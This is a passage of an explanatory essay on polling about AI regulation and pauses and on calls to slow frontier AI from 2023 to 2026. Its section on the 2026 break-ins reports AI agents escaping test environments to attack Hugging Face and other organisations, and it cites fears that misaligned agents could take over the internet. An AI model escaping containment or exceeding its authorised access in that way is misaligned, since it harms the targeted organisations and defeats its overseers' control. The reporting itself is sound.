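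A ban is also unpopular when people can choose something milder. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute advocates caution about AI, so any bias in its choice of questions probably favored regulation in general. Its result still agrees with Quinnipiac's that most people want limits, and that most of them choose something short of a halt when they can.

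### How the question changes the answer

Even on a question about pace, the answer options a pollster offers can affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll. But 16% said they weren't sure, only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Without a "not sure" option, some people who have no view probably choose "about right" because it sounds safe.

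Polls can also find more support for slowing AI when they ask what should happen than when they ask whether the pace is too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey in 2023 said AI development was too fast. In an AI Policy Institute poll the same year, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The samples differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who thinks the pace is fine, or isn't sure, can easily choose "slow down" when the alternative is "speed up".

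Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 people in a sample of 1,000 say yes to everything, and the other 900 divide equally over a pause. Then 55% would say yes if the pollster asked whether AI development should pause, and 55% would also say yes if the pollster asked whether it should continue without a pause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) avoided this by asking whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI.

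A poll question can also contain an argument. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Few people would oppose getting it right, and the wording implies that going slowly will produce a better result, which opponents of a slowdown dispute. Among baby boomers 91% agreed, compared with 74% of Generation Z, while in the AP-NORC poll people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The difference may arise because older people like the advice to take things slowly, whatever the subject.

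Other questions describe a danger first. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, then asked how this made them feel about AI. The dominant feeling was fear. The result shows how people respond to the warning, but many might not have thought of this risk without the prompt.

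Mentioning a drawback should lower support if respondents see it as a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. But 77% of the same respondents wanted development to slow down or stop, so for most of them slower development wasn't a drawback. A better test would mention something they would mind, such as higher prices or a delay in new medical treatments.

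American politicians cite competition with China more than any other drawback of slowing AI. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that about 80% of voters chose careful development to manage risks, while 20% chose rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". But "careful" is an attractive word, and someone could want careful development without wanting it to be slow.

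Quinnipiac asked about the two goals separately. It found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of respondents must have held both views. Claims Journal points out that this doesn't show how they would rank the two. An AI Policy Institute poll that TIME reported in 2024 came closer to making people choose between them. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the cautious option let people choose safety without giving up the American lead, so the poll didn't test whether they would accept falling behind.

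Naming a politician can also change answers. If a pollster mentions that Sanders wrote a bill, some people will answer according to what they think of Sanders. This might matter more for AI than for abortion or immigration, because most people don't yet associate a position on AI with their party. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of partisan polarization on AI "particularly striking". In an Economist/YouGov poll from around the start of June (YouGov, 2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, however, the shares were about three-quarters and about half.

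All these effects are likely to be stronger when people know little about the subject. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, more than half of respondents said they knew "just some" (34%) or "hardly anything" (19%) about AI. Someone who has never thought about a pause has to form an opinion during the interview, and the question may be the only information they have.

Comparing polls can't show how large each effect is, because the polls also differ in date, sample and other questions. To isolate an effect, a pollster can run a split-sample experiment, randomly dividing respondents into two groups and changing one thing in the question, so that any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from that change. In an early example, published by Donald Rugg in 1941, 75% of Americans with an opinion said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy,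 but only 54% said it should "forbid" them, although the two answers have the same practical effect. If the same is true of AI, fewer people would say that superintelligence should be "banned" than that it should not be "allowed". To test how the "slow down" option affects support for a pause, a pollster could give half the sample Quinnipiac's four options and the other half the same list without "slow down".

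### How far to trust the percentages

Pollsters don't all calculate the margin of error the same way. For 1,202 people, the textbook formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.8 points, but Quinnipiac published 3.5, the margin for a simple random sample of only about 780. A gap like this usually arises because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the group resembles the population, which makes the results less precise.

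The Future of Life Institute survey reports a margin of error of 2.2 points for 2,000 people. That matches the textbook formula, so it apparently doesn't account for weighting. The AI Policy Institute poll reports 4.2 points for 1,007 people, well above the 3.1 the formula gives. The second margin is almost twice the first, probably in large part because the two were calculated differently.

The margin of error also doesn't account for people who never answer. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), which describes an earlier survey, reports that 24.9% of the people it tried to recruit joined its panel and 29.7% of the panel members it invited completed the survey, for a combined response rate of 7.4%. A poll with a low response rate can still be accurate. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, for example, but not too few people who distrust technology, unless their views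 happen to resemble those of the respondents. Nobody knows whether including such people would make the results more or less hostile to AI.

Results for small groups are less precise. In that July survey, the margin of error was 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, and so about 8 points for the difference between them. If the September margins were similar, the roughly 25-point gap between the parties was real, but a 5-point gap like YouGov's could easily be chance.

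None of these errors is likely to overturn the main finding on pace, since eight times as many people in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast" as "too slow". They also can't explain why support for a pause is 30% in one poll and about two-thirds in another. That gap is far too big for sampling error and most likely comes from the difference in questions.

### A randomised experiment in seven countries

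Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more reliable method, a conjoint experiment, to find out what people want from regulation. Respondents chose between two proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features with two options each, which makes eight possible proposals:

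| Feature | Preferred option | Other option | Gap in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | People's safety | Technological innovation | 12 points |
| Who regulates | Governments | Technology firms | About 3 points |
| Level | International | National | About 3 points |

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks in that field. The experiment produced about 128,000 comparisons.

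A 12-point gap means that people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. This understates the preference for safety. If the survey drew the features independently, both proposals had the same objective in half of the pairs, where the rate is 50% whatever people prefer. When the objectives differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 62% of the time to bring the average to 56%.

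Even the experiment's 62% is well below the 81% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that safety should come first, though the experiment's result for Americans was stronger than its average. People in the experiment had to weigh safety against other features. Random clicking also pulls the experiment's result towards 50%, whereas people who agree with everything in an ordinary poll increase support for whatever the pollster proposes. Lundgren and Tallberg still found a preference for safety when they counted only people who had passed a strict attention check.

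The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant. Yet general support for regulating AI was among the highest in China, so people can want AI regulated without putting safety far ahead of innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves. The two leading AI powers were the exceptions on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This suggests that public pressure in those two countries is less likely to produce a treaty.

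In the experiment, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, and so were people with more education. This is some evidence against the idea that people support regulation only because they don't understand AI. Support was also higher among people who thought AI was riskier. But the experiment didn't vary anyone's knowledge or fears, so the results don't prove that learning about AI makes people want more regulation.

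All eight proposals concerned particular uses of AI rather than the development of frontier models, and none was a pause or a ban. Someone who preferred the safety proposal every time might still oppose slowing development. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match public preferences are more likely to last, but they measured preferences only once, so they couldn't test this.

### Advocates and sceptics

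Advocates of regulation tend to treat all these results as one message. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, listed the Fox result in a memo as "80% of Voters Say Go Slow on AI Development", although the voters had chosen "careful" development. Fox's own headline made the same substitution. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, concluded from a January poll that "we need AI legislation now". In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* drew a similar lesson from the 72% who preferred slowing down, and argued that the result could embolden policymakers.

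There is a good case that the public leans towards caution. Pollsters with different methods and interests find that people want more of it, and the randomised experiment found the same preference for safety in most of the countries it covered. If clever wording explained the whole result, at least some polls should have found a majority for going faster. The claim that the public has endorsed a pause or any particular bill is much harder to defend.

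Some pollsters doubt that multiple-choice questions can reveal much about what people think of AI. Evan Roth Smith, a founding partner of the firm behind the Focus Poll, complains in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* that too much polling "feels and sounds the same", and he proposes letting people answer in their own words. His firm sells that kind of poll, and its question about the AI executive's warning shows that open-ended questions can be just as leading. He is probably right that the answer "slow down" leaves out a lot. Quinnipiac's 47% would include both someone who wants companies to test a model for another month and someone who wants to halve the industry's spending.

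The polls also show no clear preference for who should make the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, but only 54% said the US government should create rules for private AI companies, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Many of the 97% may therefore be content with voluntary commitments like those companies have already made. In the Fox poll, the technology industry itself was the most popular choice to oversee AI, with 28%, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About six in ten therefore wanted some part of government to do it, but they disagreed about which part.

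## Whether concern lasts and whether it decides votes

To learn whether worry about AI outlasts the news that prompted it, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question, in the same words, for years. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare.

One of the best series asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) has used the same wording since December 2022. (A 2021 version also explained what AI programs do.) These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited, with the age groups from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

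| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the next survey, at the end of July 2023, and has barely changed since. The December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, when Google searches had already surged, but concern was only one point higher than in 2021. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Because there was no survey during those months, the series can't be used to separate the effects of these events.

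The share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction also rose. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number* (2023) reported that it was 5% in 2016 and still only 7% in February 2022, but 17% about 15 months later.

Overall concern among Americans has been flat since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found the same pattern among the young when Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share of adults under 30 who said it did was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In both series, worry among the young dipped slightly in 2024 and then climbed steeply, so the rise is unlikely to be a sampling error.

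Among adults of all ages, some other measures fell and then recovered. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) included a question about extinction, which YouGov (2025) repeated. The table adds that question and a Quinnipiac University Poll question for workers.

| Repeated question | 2023 | 2025 | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% (2026) |
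| Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May) | 21% (April) | 30% (March 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (November) | 37% (March) | 43% (June 2025) |

The dip in worry about jobs could be chance, but all three measures were lower in 2025 than in 2023 and then rose. By contrast, the share of workers who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their job or hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35% in all four readings from July 2023 to June 2025.

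Among all adults, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative came closest to rising steadily, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. That looks more like a gradual change than a spike, though it covers only six months.

### Too few polls to catch a release

Posting about DeepSeek on Bluesky rose and fell within days. If opinion shifted and returned just as quickly, an annual poll would almost always miss the change. But two surveys happened to come at useful times.

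YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) began the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. It found that 32% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive, compared with 26% in late June. The margin of error for the difference is about 5.6 points, so the increase may not be real, but public alarm clearly didn't surge. Reddit users were complaining bitterly about GPT-5 that month, but the wider public doesn't seem to have shared their mood.

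The other survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned mostly the same people in February–March and June–July 2026, before and after Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. Over the same period, opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift.

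This is decent evidence that the Mythos announcement didn't cause a large, lasting rise in demand for regulation. A smaller rise is possible, since the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points. Demand could also have jumped in April and fallen back by June.

More frequent polls would help only if they were also large. A difference of up to about 4.4 points between two simple random samples of 1,000 people could easily be due to chance, and weighting widens that range. To measure the effect of a release, a pollster would need to start polling before it, repeat the same question every week or so, and interview several thousand people each time.

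### How a new law can cool demand for rules

Wlezien's thermostatic model gives another reason to be careful with trends. In the model, demand for more policy (R) equals the preferred level of policy (P*) minus the present level (P). Pollsters rarely measure P* directly. They usually ask whether the government is doing too little, too much or about the right amount, which shows only whether R is positive, negative or close to zero.

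Suppose 100 people prefer the levels of AI regulation below, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. A new law raises the level from 2 to 4.

| Preferred level | People | Answer before the law | Answer after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Too much | Too much |
| 2 | 24 | About right | Too much |
| 4 | 28 | Too little | About right |
| 6 | 25 | Too little | Too little |
| 8 | 15 | Too little | Too little |

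Before the law, 68 people say the government has done too little and 8 say it has done too much. Afterwards, 40 say too little and 32 say too much. Everyone still wants what they wanted before, and the 28 people who moved from "too little" to "about right" did so because they got the law they hoped for. A newspaper could nevertheless report that support for regulating AI had collapsed.

The model therefore predicts that the share of people who say "too little" will fall after the first major AI law, if people notice it. But P* can change too. Suppose a more capable AI model comes out at the same time, and its release leads everyone to want regulation two points stricter than before. Then 68 people still say "too little" and 8 still say "too much", and an analyst who looked only at the poll might conclude that nobody had noticed the law or the AI model. Researchers test the theory by checking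 whether P has a negative effect on demand after allowing for changes in P*.

No AI poll has yet provided such a test. Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI, so no national poll series covers the periods before and after one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found steady demand, which the model predicts when policy doesn't change, but many other theories would predict it too.

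State laws offer a possible test. Demand for regulation should have fallen in California after SB 53 passed and risen in Colorado after the legislature weakened its AI Act in May 2026. Researchers would need separate state polls, ideally with readings from before the laws changed, because a national sample of 1,320 would include only about 150 Californians and 20 people from Colorado.

### What people call the country's main problem

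Support for regulating AI is widespread, but the issue's salience, or weight compared with other issues, appears low.

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country (Gallup, 2026). The table of answers in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. In every month since April 2026, 1% or less have named the closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology". That is far below the 68% who want the government to do more about AI.

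Gallup's question probably understates concern about AI somewhat. A person who answers "unemployment" might be thinking of AI, but Gallup would have no reason to count that answer under technology. Someone can also care a lot about AI and still think inflation is a bigger problem.

The November 2026 exit poll results seem completely different. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives an exit-poll figure of 56% who called them a "crucial or major factor".

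The question combined AI and data centers, so the 56% would include both a voter who was angry about a data center's effect on the electricity bill and a voter who feared superintelligence. The share who cared about AI apart from data centers could be almost anything up to that figure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) treated data centers as the main subject, reporting that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This is probably not independent confirmation of the 56%, because the polling firm SSRS conducted exit polls for a consortium of major media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026).

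Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked, and nearly nine in ten named the cost of living. Just over one in ten did not, so at least three-quarters of the 56% who named AI and data centers must also have named the cost of living. Gallup's question has people choose among all problems, whereas the exit poll let voters rate each issue separately, which accounts for much of the gap between Gallup's 1% and the exit poll's 56%.

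Voters can sincerely call an issue a "major factor" even if it didn't change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who likes a Democratic candidate's position on AI can truthfully give that answer even if they would have voted for the candidate anyway. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In its analysis of how the Democrats won, CBS News (2026) pointed to the economy, Donald Trump's tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran.

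Lau and colleagues nevertheless write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate from Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, did make data centers central to their campaigns, and William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan while calling for a pause on AI development. But Democrats gained almost everywhere that year, so estimating how much the issue helped these candidates would require comparing them with similar Democrats who hardly mentioned it. The claim of a mandate could still affect legislation if enough members of Congress believe it.

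### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found almost identical levels of concern about AI among Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%). Fifteen months later, AP-NORC found a gap of roughly 25 points between the parties on whether AI is developing too fast. Being concerned about AI is different from thinking it is moving too fast, so these results don't show that the parties split in between.

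Better evidence of a split comes from a repeated question about AI causing the end of humanity. The share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The partisan gap didn't widen from the first Annenberg Public Policy Center survey to the second, however. The share who said the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

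The apparent gap between the parties also depends on the question asked. The table below combines results from the second Annenberg survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Opinion in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
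|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Government has done too little on AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby | 69% | 54% | 15 |

The largest gap between the parties is on inequality, which they argued about long before AI. Most Republicans agree with most Democrats on regulation and data centers. The "very serious" result comes from a YouGov poll conducted on September 18–21. YouGov also conducted a poll for CBS News on September 16–18, from which CBS concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". The polls were too close together for a real change of opinion to explain the difference, so it more likely comes from the questions.

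Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, the Los Angeles Times reported. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better. Trump opposes a slowdown and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 67% of adults disapproved of him on the issue.

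For now, Republican and Democratic voters differ more in how worried they are than in the direction they want policy to go. That could change if Republicans start taking their position from Trump, or if Democrats make AI rules part of their case against him. A restriction would then depend more on which party controlled Congress and the White House.

### How far arguments move people

The evidence on persuasion is limited. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by another 13 minutes of audience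 questions.

Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a change from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. It is the middle of 89 answers, so a few people crossing the 60% line could move it by a whole 20-point range. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 61% gave the same answer twice, 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one.

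Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Arguments plausibly have more effect on people who haven't heard them before, but these groups are far too small to confirm that.

The study is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the effect. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and people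 who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree.

The second survey also took place at the event, so nobody knows whether the higher estimates lasted until the next day or until an election. It also included no questions about a pause or a ban. Someone who raised their estimate of the danger could still think a ban would fail or let another country take the lead.

A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to read a case for restricting AI, a case against it, or something unrelated, then ask the same policy question that day and again a month or two later. The third group would matter because people's answers vary even without an experiment, and a researcher could mistake some of that variation for persuasion. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people twice about AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between their answers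 was 0.64, well short of 1, although the overall percentages had hardly changed.

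## Public calls for a pause and the voluntary measures that followed

Widespread worry about AI can last for years without affecting policy unless somebody turns it into a demand. Five calls to slow or stop frontier AI have attracted wide attention since 2023. By early December 2026, none had led to a binding pause in the United States. Companies adopted several limits of their own, but they could lift most of them whenever they chose.

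### The six-month pause that nobody took

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated eight days later, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

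Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign the letter calling for a pause, which eventually had 31,810 signatories. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on March 29.

Some of the objections came from people who were also critical of the AI companies. The letter's first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, but they attacked the letter for dwelling on hypothetical future minds instead of the harm that companies were already causing. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that both kinds of harm deserve attention. It also admitted that people had maliciously added false names to the list of signatories.

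Others thought six months was too short to help. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later that year among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to spend more than six months preparing to train their next big models, so a company could have complied without delaying anything.

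Critics also worried about a "compute overhang". During a pause, chips keep getting cheaper even though nobody trains a larger model. When the pause ends, every company can use the better hardware at once, so AI improves in one jump instead of in small steps that researchers can study. A longer pause would lead to a larger jump. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, a company could buy about 1.19 times as much after six months and four times as much after four years. The objection is therefore fairly weak against the six-month pause the institute asked for, but much stronger against a pause of several years.

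Six months later, no major lab had announced a pause. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but this was the company's own schedule. In July, Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. That month, seven companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release. In October, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs but didn't limit what they could train.

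### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute's next big call had no obvious trigger. On October 22, 2025, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warned that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, a forecast rather than a reaction to a particular model.

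AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories. They included the conservative activist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI. By August 2026, the institute's count had reached 134,015, more than four times the total for the 2023 letter. The heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign.

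Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the proposal as a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A prohibition with conditions for ending it is a pause, but the signatories didn't specify how much public support would count as strong, or who would decide that scientists agreed. The pause would become a ban if nobody ever declared these conditions met.

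Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the existing, unregulated development of AI, so the other 95% would include anyone who wanted the companies to race under a few rules.

The institute followed the statement with a much milder message. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reported in February that the institute was paying for an $8 million advertising campaign. The ads asked whether children would still grow up with human friends and teachers, and one ended with a demand to "regulate AI". The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence permanently, but Congress hadn't passed it by early December.

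### How the break-ins of 2026 changed who was asking

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

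The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it came from inside a leading company and gave people who feared losing control of AI a real case to point to.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. The cited copy (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,171 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request, although OpenAI had been silent about the 2023 letter when Fortune reported it.

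The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research on its successors. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the request as a call to slow down. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the employees wanted to be able to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to do so now.

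This wording attracted signers with differing views. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another lab, hoped the companies would design ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The letter is good evidence of concern inside the companies, but it does not show that all 1,200 signers wanted a slowdown.

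The break-in can't fully explain the letter either, because the employees gave automated research as their reason and had probably started collecting signatures before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The break-in seems to have had a clearer effect on Altman, who discussed it in a podcast interview that week and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

More insiders spoke up that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives, and David Robinson, an OpenAI safety official, resigned soon afterwards. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported. Wang urged the industry to change course but didn't demand a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded one in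 response.

### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow down immediately. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

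His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

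Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said pacing didn't mean halting training. He still thought the 2023 letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. President Trump disagreed. Asked about a slowdown the next day, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and then complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) reports these replies, and also that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

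On November 30, Amodei published a second part with proposals for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The wait would matter more as development got faster. If a company needs T days to build each model and then has to wait w days, it can complete 365/(T + w) rounds of self-improvement a year. With a 90-day wait, a company that needs 180 days per model would slow from about 2 rounds a year to 1.4, while one that needs 30 days would slow from about 12 to 3. Even with instant development, a company could complete only about four rounds a year. The formula overstates the delay, though, because the company could keep working with its older models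 during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought the proposed waits were still too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice, but it is about an eighth of the lower end of the "extra year or two" that he hoped a slowdown would buy. Companies also kept releasing models. By November 19, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

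The evaluators got less access than Amodei had promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi credited the labs with letting evaluators in but wrote that the evaluators didn't have full employee-like access, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect. Evaluators with partial access may miss information that a company leaves out, even if they can confirm what it shows them.

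### Irreplaceable and the demand for a freeze

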